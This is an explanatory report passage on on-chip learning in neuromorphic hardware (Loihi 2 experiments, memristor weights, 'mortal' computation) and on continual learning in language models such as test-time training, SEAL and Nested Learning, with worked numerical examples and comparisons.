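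Once someone adds memristors, each pair will hold opposite states, and the circuit will check only which of the two conducts better. In simulations, this design tolerated considerable drift and variation, as long as one conductance stayed at least ten times the other. The design is less precise, because a pair that could represent many weight values stores only "high" or "low". The interface circuits also take up a lot of the chip.

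### Copying and inspecting an analogue weight

Engineers can copy a digital weight exactly, but copying an analogue weight introduces errors. For example, a memristor with a conductance of 50.00 µS might be read as 50.05 µS. Program-and-verify might then set the copy to 49.8 µS, and a week later the copy could have drifted to 50.6 µS. One such error hardly matters, but a network contains thousands of them.

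Even a perfect copy of the conductances could fail on another chip. Suppose a neuron should fire when its column carries at least 10 µA, but the readout circuit on chip A measures 2 µA too much. Learning on chip A may produce weights that give a true current of 9 µA for a certain pattern. Chip A measures 11 µA, so the neuron fires. Chip B has an accurate readout circuit and measures 9 µA, so the same neuron does not fire. The learned conductances work only in combination with chip A's error. For this reason, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* concludes that developers must train, or at least fine-tune, a network on each analogue system that will run it.

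The same difficulty also affects inspection. Analogue weights can be read, and Renaudineau and colleagues read every device after every update. But the conductances don't fully determine what the chip will do, because its behaviour also depends on its neurons, amplifiers and wiring. *Neuromorphic Programming* (2024) says that engineers can often read only part of the state of analogue and mixed-signal systems. Both problems make it harder to save a version of the system and return to it later.

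### Mortal computation

Hinton called this "mortal" computation in 2022, in the paper that introduced Forward-Forward. The weights are useful only on one particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him. He called computation on an ordinary computer "immortal" because the same program or weights can run on any copy of the hardware, so what the network has learned survives the loss of one machine.

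In return, the hardware can be far more efficient. A digital chip spends energy on making every transistor behave as exactly 0 or 1. An analogue chip can use the physics of its devices to calculate, but *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that manufacturing differences then unavoidably affect the result. A company with a million mortal devices would have to train each one instead of sending them all an improved set of weights.

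The term doesn't fit most of today's neuromorphic chips. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Akida are digital, so even the weights they learn during use can be copied to another chip of the same kind. IBM's HERMES is analogue, but a network trained elsewhere and loaded onto it still exists as a file if the chip fails.

Mixed-signal chips are in between. The weights on TEXEL, which are one bit each, and on BrainScaleS-2 can be copied exactly, but the neurons differ from one chip to the next. The closest match is a memristor layer that has learned on its own chip, and so far such layers are small. If the Tsinghua chip broke, its owners could reload 78,400 weights from the original file and would lose only what the chip had since learned in the other 1,000.

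## How well has learning on a chip worked in experiments?

Researchers have taught neuromorphic chips to recognise digits, gestures and everyday objects by changing weights on the chip. In a recent test, a Loihi 2 chip learned to tell apart 40 kinds of object about as well as a common method running on a conventional processor, and its learning steps used far less energy. But the tasks have been small, people have supplied the labels, and the tests with photographs or video relied heavily on a network already trained elsewhere.

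### Learning new objects on Loihi 2

The 40-object test comes from *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, which Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026) revised in October. Intel funded the work. Their system, CLP-SNN, is a spiking version of an algorithm called Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP), and the researchers believe it is the first online continual learner on Loihi 2.

A conventional image network first reduces each video frame to a list of 1,280 numbers, called features. CLP-SNN stores some of these lists as prototypes, each with a label such as "laptop". To identify a new frame, it finds the most similar prototype and reports its label. To measure similarity, it scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other, and adds up the products. A score of 1 means the scaled lists are identical.

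Suppose there are only two features, and the network has stored (1, 0) for "mug" and (0, 1) for "laptop". A frame with features (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 for the mug and 0.6 for the laptop, so the network outputs "mug".

On the chip, each prototype is a neuron whose input weights are the prototype's features. When a frame arrives, each neuron's stored value jumps to its similarity score and then climbs at a steady rate. The neuron with the highest score reaches the threshold first, and its spike resets all the others. The chip can therefore find the best match without collecting all the scores in one place. If two neurons fire in the same time step, a program on an ordinary computer breaks the tie.

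Another neuron detects novelty. If no prototype fires within 11 time steps, this neuron makes an unused prototype neuron copy the frame's features into its weights. In one test, this happened whenever the best score was below 0.71. A frame halfway between the mug and the laptop, at (0.707, 0.707), would score 0.707 for both, so the network would store it as something new.

### The self-normalising update

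In the full version of CLP-SNN, the winning prototype also changes after each answer, according to the rule

Δw = α · (r · x − |r| · y · w)

Here x is the list of features, w is the prototype, y is its similarity score and α is its learning rate. The feedback r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For every prototype that didn't win, r is 0, so that prototype doesn't change.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the mug prototype (1, 0) correctly wins for the frame (0.8, 0.6). Its score is 0.8, so the change is 0.1 × [(0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.06), and the prototype becomes (1, 0.06). This turns it slightly towards the frame and keeps its length almost exactly 1. Without the second term, it would have become (1.08, 0.06), and it would keep growing with every correct answer. A longer prototype scores higher for every frame, so it would start to win when it shouldn't.

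The original CLP algorithm prevented this by dividing the prototype by its length after every update. That calculation needs all 1,280 weights at once, but Loihi 2's learning engine works on one connection at a time. The engine can calculate the second term in the new rule because that term depends only on the connection's own weight and the neuron's score.

If "mug" had been the wrong answer, the same rule would have changed the prototype to (0.84, −0.06). The prototype would have turned away from the frame and become shorter, so it would respond more weakly until later correct answers restored its length.

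The learning rate α starts at 1 and shrinks as a prototype gives correct answers, falling to a third after four in a row. This makes prototypes with a good record hard to overwrite.

### The OpenLORIS test

OpenLORIS is a collection of videos for testing object recognition in robots. It shows 121 objects from 40 categories. Hajizada and colleagues used 60 labelled frames from each clip and presented them once, in their original order. In the "1-shot" test, the network learned from one clip per category, one category after another, so a "shot" was 60 frames rather than a single picture. The "25-shot" test had 25 rounds with one clip per category in each, about 60,000 frames in total.

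They compared CLP-SNN with the original CLP and three other methods that can learn continually:

- Nearest class mean (NCM) stores one running average for each category.
- Replay keeps 800 earlier samples and trains on 50 of them alongside each new one.
- Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) stores category averages and also tracks how the features vary together, which takes a table of 1,280 by 1,280 numbers.

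All of them used the same features. The conventional methods ran on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, and the table gives the time and energy for its GPU. Each step is one prediction and one update.

| Method | Hardware | Accuracy, 1-shot | Accuracy, 25-shot | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
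| NCM | Jetson GPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 1.60 ms | 11.02 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA | Jetson GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

The differences in the 1-shot test are too small to rank the methods, because each method's accuracy varied by two or three percentage points across the three runs. The 25-shot results varied much less. In that test, CLP-SNN almost matched Replay without storing a separate set of old samples for retraining, but SLDA was clearly better than both. SLDA got 3.8% of its answers wrong, compared with 10% for CLP-SNN.

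The researchers also measured forgetting by subtracting the network's final accuracy on each category from the highest accuracy it had reached on that category. A network that once recognised 80% of laptops and finished at 67% would have a forgetting score of 0.13 for laptops. In the 1-shot test, the average score over all categories was 0.13 for CLP-SNN and 0.11 for CLP. Two methods without protection against forgetting scored 0.55 and 0.65, and lost most of what they had learned about the early categories within a few steps.

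This score mixes the effect of changes to stored prototypes with the effect of having more categories to choose from. A network trained only on mugs and laptops has an easy choice, which gets harder as categories are added, so its accuracy on laptops can drop even if its laptop prototypes never change. Loihi 2 never adjusts a stored prototype, so most of the 0.13 must come from competition with newer prototypes.

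### What the chip did not do

The chip could not run the full update rule, which Hajizada and colleagues attribute to limits in the current software. When the chip gave a wrong answer, it stored the frame as an additional prototype. In effect, it compared each new frame with a growing collection of labelled examples.

They also compared the two approaches in simulation. These are the results for the 1-shot test, with the same novelty threshold of 0.75 for every version:

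| Version | Accuracy | Prototypes stored |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLP | 57.0% | 127 |
| Each prototype written once, 8-bit weights | 56.9% | 242 |
| Full CLP-SNN rule, high-precision weights | 56.1% | 104 |
| Full CLP-SNN rule, 8-bit weights | 51.4% | 107 |

Writing each prototype once works as well as CLP but needs about twice as many prototypes. The full rule needs fewer, but it loses accuracy with the chip's 8-bit weights, because most of a prototype's weight changes become too small for 8 bits to represent as its learning rate shrinks. So even if Intel fixed the software, the full rule would probably save memory but lose some accuracy. In the 25-shot simulation the loss was smaller, 90.1% compared with 92.8%.

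### How much of the saving comes from the hardware

CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy per step than Replay on the Jetson's GPU, but this comparison changes both the algorithm and the hardware. Replay trains on 51 samples per step, so it needs more energy than CLP even on the same GPU. When the GPU ran CLP, which is nearly the same algorithm as CLP-SNN, Loihi 2 used 183 times less energy and was 4.2 times faster. The Jetson's CPU ran CLP faster and with less energy than its GPU did. Compared with that CPU, Loihi 2 used 70 times less energy and was 1.6 times faster.

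These figures include the power the Jetson draws when idle. If we count only the extra energy each machine uses while working, the advantage over the GPU drops from 183 times to about 88.

Loihi 2 used less energy than the Jetson running CLP, even though it did more than six times as many operations per step. The Jetson's GPU spent most of its time starting each small task, regardless of how much arithmetic the task involved, and it drew similar power throughout. On Loihi 2, each operation ran next to the memory that held its weight and used very little power.

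The team also tested which kinds of sparse activity saved time. Running the learning engine once per frame instead of at every time step made the whole process 5.6 times faster. Updating only the winning prototype took just as long as updating all of them, because the engine reads every adjustable connection before it applies the signal that selects which neuron should learn. A rule that adjusts only a few connections therefore has little benefit on this hardware. Hajizada and colleagues suggest that future chips should check the signal first.

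All these comparisons leave out the image network that produces the features. It ran on a conventional GPU, and its weights never changed. Even a compressed 8-bit version uses 6.7 millijoules per frame on the Jetson, not counting idle power. Adding CLP on the same GPU brings the total to 7.85 millijoules. Moving only the learning step to Loihi 2 would reduce this to about 6.71 millijoules, saving roughly 15% before counting the energy needed to send data between the chips. The saving could be much larger if the image network also ran on efficient hardware.

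The time and energy figures also come from a network with room for 300 prototypes, but the 25-shot test needed about 1,300 in the team's simulation of the chip. Because the chip does more work when more prototypes are available, 0.05 millijoules is probably too low for the network that reached 90.0%. The published times exclude the exchange with an ordinary computer, which compared each answer with the correct label and sent the result back to the chip.

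### An earlier experiment with smells

All the earlier hardware demonstrations of continual learning known to Hajizada and colleagues ran on the first Loihi chip. In one of them, published by Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland in 2020, the chip learned to identify gases. Intel publicised the result as a chip that could "sniff out hazardous chemicals".

Imam and Cleland's network imitated part of the brain's smell system and learned using local rules based on timing. It learned ten gases from recordings made by 72 sensors in a wind tunnel, with one sample per gas. Imam and Cleland then replaced a large share of the sensor readings, typically 60%, with random values. The network pulled these damaged patterns back towards the stored ones and usually identified the gas. It added new neurons for each gas, so learning a second gas did not erase the first.

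Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker repeated parts of the study and found three problems, which they describe in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2023). First, the sensors' readings drift over time, and the people who made the recordings had measured one gas after another over nine months, so the drift alone could reveal which gas was being tested. When Dennler and colleagues gave the network readings from five seconds before the gas entered the tunnel, it classified them as toluene just as confidently as readings taken with the gas present.

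Second, the original tests mostly used the same samples for training and testing. When 60% of the 72 readings were replaced, about 29 still exactly matched what the network had stored. When Dennler and colleagues tested the network on a separate recording of the same gas, the network failed. After they corrected for drift, it failed even without added noise.

Third, they matched or beat the network's accuracy with eight lines of ordinary Python code. The code stored one sample per gas and counted how many readings in a new sample exactly matched those in each stored sample. It also ran faster on a laptop than the network did on Loihi.

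Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) answered in *Reply to: Limitations in odour recognition and generalization in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*. They accepted that the data suffered from drift but said this didn't matter, because they had wanted to study how a network removes interference from a pattern, whatever the pattern's source. They also agreed that the network could not recognise a new release of the same gas. The gas spreads differently each time, so each sensor is exposed to a different concentration. They said this part of the network was not designed to cope with that, and that an earlier processing stage, which they had left out, was supposed to help.

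Moyal and colleagues defended the network more strongly against the Python program. The program always picks one of the ten gases, so it labeled all 100 of their randomly generated patterns as known gases, while the Loihi network rejected 99 of them. The program also depends on exact matches. When they added 1 to every reading, it got all ten gases wrong, although the patterns had hardly changed.

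The program is a poor gas detector, but its success on the original test still shows that the test was easy, since the program can only find exact copies. The two sides also agree that the chip could repair a damaged copy of a stored pattern but couldn't recognise the same gas on another occasion. That result matters most for anyone who wants to use such a chip. The critique didn't test whether learning new gases erased old ones, so the original claim that it didn't erase them still stands for the stored patterns.

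### Backpropagation on Loihi

The most ambitious of the older experiments trained more than one layer. Alpha Renner and colleagues ran every step of backpropagation on the first Loihi chip, as described in *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (first released in 2021, published in a journal in 2024).

A ring of 12 neurons keeps the forward signals and the error signals apart. The neurons pass a single spike around the ring, and each one switches on certain layers when it has the spike. In steps 1 to 3, the image passes through the input, hidden and output layers. In step 4, the chip compares the output with the label. In the remaining steps, it sends the errors back through a reversed copy of the output weights and changes the connections.

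The learning rule itself is simple. A connection changes if the neurons at both ends fire in the same step, and a signal shared by the whole chip determines whether the connection gets stronger or weaker. The ring ensures that two neurons fire together only when backpropagation requires a change.

The network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with 164,000 weights between them. After 60 passes through the MNIST handwritten digits, it identified 95.7% of the test images, and its best result was 96.2%. An equivalent program on a GPU was as accurate but drew about 100 times as much power when it processed only a few images at a time. More complex networks of the same kind, trained in software, reach 98.5%.

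Processing one image with learning took 0.592 millijoules, almost 240 times the 0.0025 millijoules used by a smaller version of the network that only ran inference, without learning. If each pass covered all 60,000 of MNIST's training images, the 60 passes would have taken about an hour and a half.

Renner and colleagues also collected results from other chips that had learned MNIST:

| Chip | Year | Network | What learned on the chip | Accuracy |
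|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 2018 | 256 inputs, 10 outputs | One layer | 84.5% |
| Unnamed custom chip | 2019 | Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | An alternative to backpropagation | 98.1% |
| SPOON | 2020 | A convolutional layer and 10 outputs | An alternative to backpropagation | 95.3% |
| Loihi | 2021 | Two convolutional layers, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs | An alternative to backpropagation | 94.7% |
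| Loihi | 2021 | 400 hidden neurons, 10 outputs | Backpropagation | 96.2% |

(A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image.) The experiments used different networks and prepared the images differently, so the table can't show which learning method is best. But the custom chip from 2019 had the highest accuracy without exact backpropagation, so exact backpropagation isn't necessary for a good score on MNIST. MNIST is too easy to show whether the alternatives would match it on harder tasks.

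Renner and colleagues say that their chip did not learn continually. It went through the same images 60 times, in a new random order each time, much as in training on a GPU. Further work would have to show that it could learn a new digit without forgetting the others or going through the whole dataset again.

### Training on SpiNNaker2

Researchers have also trained multi-layer and recurrent networks on SpiNNaker2, whose general-purpose cores can run more complicated learning rules than Loihi's learning engine. In *Event-Based Backpropagation on the Neuromorphic Platform SpiNNaker2*, Béna and colleagues (2024) used EventProp, which calculates exact gradients and sends errors between layers as brief messages, just as it sends spikes. They trained the network on Yin-Yang, the task with curved borders that single-layer networks can't do well. They describe the result as a proof of concept, and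 the chip still processed examples in batches.

Two years earlier, *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* reported a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into one another, that learned from scratch with e-prop. It learned from one example at a time, which is closer to what a device in use would have to do. According to Béna and colleagues, this work used a prototype of SpiNNaker2 built from reprogrammable chips.

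### Scale, labels and pre-training

All these networks are small. The Loihi 2 network in the energy test had 384,000 adjustable weights between its features and its prototypes, more than twice as many as the backpropagation network. The Tsinghua memristor chip changed only 1,000 weights. CLP-SNN would become harder to fit on a chip as it grew, because every prototype needs a connection to every other one to silence it. This takes 90,000 connections with 300 prototypes and would take 9 million with 3,000. Hajizada and colleagues think a central neuron could pass on the signal and avoid most of these connections.

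The experiments also depend on far more labels than a device in use is likely to get. In the OpenLORIS test, the chip received the correct label for each of the 60,000 frames. A household robot's owner might correct it only a few times a day, and sometimes wrongly. If the owner called a mug a bowl, the version of CLP-SNN that ran on Loihi 2 would treat its own correct answer as an error, store the mug as an example of a bowl, and never revise that prototype.

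The need for pre-training depends on the task. Renner's network started from random weights, but its inputs were black-and-white digits of 20 by 20 pixels. CLP-SNN relied on an image network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs to process the video frames of OpenLORIS. Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that a large change in surroundings might require the image network to adapt too.

Benchmarks also differ in how well they test learning during use. MNIST was made for training on a fixed collection of images, and a chip can score well on it after training on every image dozens of times. The OpenLORIS test is stricter, because the network gets each frame once and has to classify it before learning from it. However, the published accuracy comes from separate tests between periods of learning, so it doesn't count the mistakes the network made while learning. Hajizada and colleagues note that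 studies of online continual learning rarely report how long each update takes, and that nobody had compared the earlier Loihi systems with such methods on conventional devices. Their own test is a clear improvement in both respects, but it is short: its 60,000 frames would amount to about half an hour of video at 30 frames per second.

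## Could large AI models learn continuously, and would they need neuromorphic chips?

Researchers have built language models that update their own weights while processing text, and these models run on ordinary GPUs, so continuous learning doesn't require neuromorphic chips. The language models that have run on chips such as Loihi 2 are small, and their weights stayed fixed. Neuromorphic chips might still use less energy for frequent small updates, especially in battery-powered devices, but the evidence for that comes from much simpler networks.

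### Four meanings of "learning"

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that her son is allergic to peanuts. On Friday she starts a new conversation and asks for a biscuit recipe. People might say that the system "learned" about the allergy in any of these four cases:

| Kind of learning | What happens to the fact | Do the weights change? | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the context | The model processes it as part of Monday's conversation | No | The model has no record of the allergy |
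| External memory | Other software saves a note and adds it to later conversations | No | The model can avoid peanuts if the software finds the note |
| Periodic retraining | The developer uses the conversation to train the next version | Yes, before release | Probably nothing, unless the new version is out and retained this detail |
| Weight changes during use | The system adjusts its weights during or just after the conversation | Yes, immediately | The model may avoid peanuts if the system kept the new weights |

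Only the last row is continuous learning as this section uses the term. External memory also changes how a system behaves from one session to the next, so a test on Monday may not predict Friday's answer even though the weights are identical. Names don't always distinguish external memory from continuous learning. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a system with two memories, one for recent pairs of prompts and responses and one for pairs that come up often or seem important. The system found a usable stored response for 47.7% of 310 test prompts. The paper presents the system as a practical approximation of Nested Learning, a Google method that changes weights, but both memories are caches outside the network.

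Periodic retraining can be frequent. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that its developer updates every hour with news from the internet. All its users still have the same model at any moment, whereas a system that learns from each conversation could soon have different weights for each user.

Such systems were still unusual at the end of 2025. Tandon and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, wrote that most AI systems remain static after deployment. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, made the same point about language models and compared them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. Both groups tested research models on benchmarks, so their results don't show how well continuous learning would work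 in a product with millions of users.

### Test-time training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each next token. A standard transformer, the usual design for these models, compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Tandon and colleagues limited the comparisons to a window of about 8,000 tokens. To retain some information from earlier text, they had the model train on the text while processing it.

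Suppose a novel introduces a Captain Ilse Varga. After "Captain Ilse", the model might give "Varga" a probability of 1%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or −ln 0.01 = 4.6. A gradient step might raise the probability to 5%, which lowers the loss to 3.0. When the captain returns 50,000 tokens later, her first appearance is far outside the window, but the changed weights still make "Varga" more likely.

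The text contains the correct answer to every prediction, so nobody has to label it. This is a large advantage over the object-recognition test on Loihi 2, where the chip needed a label for every video frame.

The model updates its weights once per batch of about 1,000 tokens, or 128 times in a text of 128,000 tokens. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. The researchers placed a fixed layer next to each of them to protect what the model had already learned. They also prepared the starting weights for these updates. For each training text, they let the model make its updates, then adjusted the starting weights to reduce the updated model's loss. In a small demonstration, test-time training without this preparation was only slightly better than no test-time training.

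The largest model had 3 billion weights. Its average loss was lower than that of a transformer with full attention at every text length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed the text 2.7 times as fast on an Nvidia H100. Some of the advantage in loss appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so the lower loss alone doesn't prove that the updates helped. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights are better at early tokens because they don't have to suit the whole text. The comparison with windowed attention alone is stronger evidence, because that model did badly on long texts and improved greatly once the researchers added updates.

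The method is poor at retaining exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training compresses the text into a limited number of weights and loses details that seem irrelevant, which might include a single mention of a peanut allergy.

The changes also don't last, because the model starts each new text from the same initial weights. Behrouz and colleagues therefore count test-time training as a form of learning from context. Developers could skip the reset. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that learned from a video stream of its workstation, where performance improved much more without the reset than with it. However, skipping the reset would also leave unhelpful updates in the weights.

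The model also trains on its own writing once it has produced a full batch. The researchers had it continue books for 8,000 tokens, examined about 20 of the results, and found them reasonable. This test is too small to show what would happen after months of such training.

More recent work has tried to combine fast training with finer control over each update. GPUs are most efficient when they process tokens in chunks, but chunked methods usually lose the separate learning rate for each token, as well as momentum, which carries part of one update into the next. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), from researchers in Karlsruhe and Singapore, gives a formula that keeps both while processing the whole chunk in parallel. All gradients in a chunk still use the weights from its start, so the method isn't fully token-by-token learning. The researchers trained models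 of up to 1.3 billion weights. These retrieved more than 90% of passkeys from texts eight times as long as those used in training, so poor recall may be avoidable. The two projects used different models and text lengths, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Self-adapting language models

SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, is meant to make lasting changes to a model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Given a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932, for instance, it might write "The bridge existed before the Second World War." Ordinary training software then uses the passage and these statements to update the model. The update changes only a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, which takes much less computation than retraining the full network.

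The model first has to learn what kind of material helps. For each passage, it writes several versions of the material, called self-edits. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each version, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text. It then trains the model to write more like the versions that led to the best answers.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on short encyclopedia passages:

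| Training material | Correct answers after one passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the improvement came from restating it. When the model learned 200 passages in a single training run, SEAL scored 43.8%, still the best of the group.

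A second test used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a smaller model with about 1 billion weights. SEAL succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to write self-edits. But the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The team had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings.

When the researchers updated the SEAL model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although the model didn't collapse. They had not built in any protection against forgetting. The preparation is also slow, because training and testing one copy takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five versions of each passage, would take about four to six hours if the copies ran one at a time.

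People still decide how SEAL learns. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses the newer Qwen3-8B, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model. In both projects, the model can produce only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then uses these to update the model. SEAL also needs questions with known answers while it learns to write self-edits, so it can't yet learn this skill from unlabelled text alone.

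### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues try to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. For example, if three blocks of weights update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, they change 32, 8 and 2 times over 16,000 tokens. The first block adapts quickly but may soon overwrite what it has stored. The slower blocks may still hold that information, and in some versions of the design they can pass it back.

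The team's full design, Hope, combines these blocks with a part that generates its own learning targets and learning rates. In one test, the researchers added the multi-speed blocks to existing Llama 3 models and continued training them on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of request in messages to a bank. They were more accurate than the same models using context alone, and than two established methods for continual learning.

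A translation test measured forgetting more directly. The models received material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and had to translate both into English. Ordinary learning from context worked fairly well when a model learned only one of the languages, but performance dropped sharply when it learned both in sequence. The version with three additional memory levels learned both in sequence and almost matched the single-language scores.

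Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope from scratch with 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. That makes it a good language model for its size, but these tests don't measure whether it keeps learning over time. Hope scored 24.8% at recalling a long random identifier from 16,000 tokens, while the transformer scored 40.8%.

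Whether what the model learns lasts until Friday depends on the version. In one, the faster blocks return to their starting values when their stretch of text ends, so a chatbot built this way would change its weights on Monday and could still recommend peanut biscuits on Friday.

### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

The two best-known attempts to connect language models with neuromorphic computing involved no learning on a neuromorphic chip:

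| Model | Size | Where training took place | Where it ran | Learning on a neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free model | 370 million weights | In an earlier project, with software written for GPUs | Partly on Loihi 2 | None |
| SpikingBrain | 7 billion and 76 billion weights | On hundreds of MetaX GPUs | On GPUs, with a smaller version on a CPU | None |

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an already trained model that avoids matrix multiplication. Each weight in the model's main layers is either zero or a fixed amount, positive or negative, so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. The team simulated the lower precision that Loihi 2 requires on a GPU and found no loss of accuracy. They then built one block of the model on a single chip. The published speed and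 energy figures for the full model are estimates based on preliminary measurements.

According to these estimates, Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens per second and use 405 millijoules per token. Two other language models on Nvidia's small Jetson computer generated 13 to 15 tokens per second and used about 720 to 1,200 millijoules per token. But the Jetson's models ran at higher precision, and one of them, from the Qwen family, was much more capable, averaging 51.1% on six language tests compared with 39.6% for the MatMul-free model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefits of the chip from those of a simpler model. The team could not run the MatMul-free model on the Jetson, which did not support the necessary software.

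*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger model. The group, led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converted the existing Qwen2.5-7B model and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The converted model's neurons output whole numbers, which a neuromorphic chip could represent as spikes. For example, an output of 3 could become three spikes, though on a GPU it stays the number 3.

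The 7-billion-weight version starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as the usual design. Most of this gain must come from its attention method, which needs less computation, since the GPUs never used real spikes. The energy saving is less certain, because *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) gives a reduction of more than 40 times for the first model but calls it "theoretical". Pan and colleagues hope their work will influence future neuromorphic chips.

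### The case for neuromorphic hardware

The best evidence for neuromorphic chips is an experiment by Hajizada and colleagues, in which a Loihi 2 chip learned from one sample at a time and used far less energy than a small GPU running almost the same algorithm.

The GPU's inefficiency with small batches also limits test-time training. Tandon and colleagues found that batches larger than 1,000 tokens made predictions worse, while smaller ones used the GPU poorly and made learning unstable. Hardware that updates efficiently after every token could remove the inefficiency, but would not by itself fix the instability, which arises because a single token can produce an extreme gradient.

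Learning separately for each user would also reduce the advantage GPUs get from batching, which depends on users sharing the same weights. In the version of Tandon's model with 760 million weights, about 88 million change during use, so users could still share the other 88%. At two bytes per weight, each user's changed weights would take 176 megabytes, or 176 terabytes for a million users.

Intel has suggested that systems like Hala Point could eventually support continuous learning in language models. Abreu and colleagues, two of whom list Intel Labs as an affiliation, think their approach could lead to "adaptive language processing" without the usual energy use, but their evidence is about inference rather than learning.

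### The case against

The first obstacle is memory. Each Loihi 2 chip holds up to 120 million connections, so a model with 7 billion weights would need at least 59 chips, even without anything added for learning. The 76-billion-weight version of SpikingBrain would need more than 630. At eight bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes up 7 gigabytes, which would just fit into the 8 gigabytes of a single Jetson.

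Li and colleagues doubt that local rules can train deep networks because of the credit-assignment problem, which adding chips would not solve. Tandon and colleagues' work on test-time training suggests how much this problem could matter. Their 760-million-weight model couldn't make good use of longer texts when they updated only one or three of its 24 layers. It needed updates in six layers, with errors passed back through all six.

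GPUs are also easier to program. Tandon and colleagues could use standard tools to spread their changing weights across several GPUs, but Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level programs for Loihi 2's neurons and replace common mathematical functions with approximations. Even adding up values from a whole layer required dedicated neurons, because each neuron can access only its own state.

GPUs are also good at processing long texts, which is most of what test-time training does. With 16,000 tokens of input, an H100 ran the MatMul-free model at 84,600 tokens per second and used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with an estimated 6,632 tokens per second and 3.7 millijoules per token for Loihi 2. With 500 tokens of input, the H100 was still faster, but it used 6.1 millijoules per token, more than the estimate for Loihi 2. Loihi 2 was both faster and more energy-efficient only when generating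 one token at a time. These results fit Katti and colleagues' view that neuromorphic chips suit small devices better than data centres.

Running test-time training on neuromorphic chips might avoid part of the credit-assignment problem. Some forms of test-time training give each layer its own learning task, such as reproducing one set of numbers from another, so the layer can update itself without an error signal from the layers above. In the simplest case, each weight change is an error multiplied by an input, which is close to what Loihi's learning engine calculates. GPUs would train the rest of the network beforehand, including the part that determines what each layer should store.

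Tandon and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPUs, using models with 760 million weights and texts of 8,000 tokens. Without updates, the loss was 2.827. Updates based on separate learning tasks in each layer reduced it to 2.818, and updates based on errors from the final output reduced it to 2.805. The layer-by-layer method achieved about 40% of the improvement that the final-output method did, although the two versions also differed in how many weights they changed. A neuromorphic version would have to work with 8-bit weights, which already caused problems for the much smaller object-recognition network on Loihi 2.

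## Why is a system that learns in use harder to predict?

On any hardware, a system that learns in use is harder to predict because its behaviour depends on everything it has processed since release, and on the order in which it processed it. Its makers can't know that history when they test it. New learning can also damage old abilities, and the system's own outputs can change what it learns next.

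### The order of the data

Consider a system with a single weight that starts at 0. The input is always 1, so the output equals the weight. After each example, the weight moves half of the way to the target. Two copies of the system get the same two examples in opposite orders:

| | First target | Weight afterwards | Second target | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
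| Copy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the system answers "yes" whenever its output is at least 0.4, copy A now answers "no" and copy B answers "yes", although both have learned from the same data.

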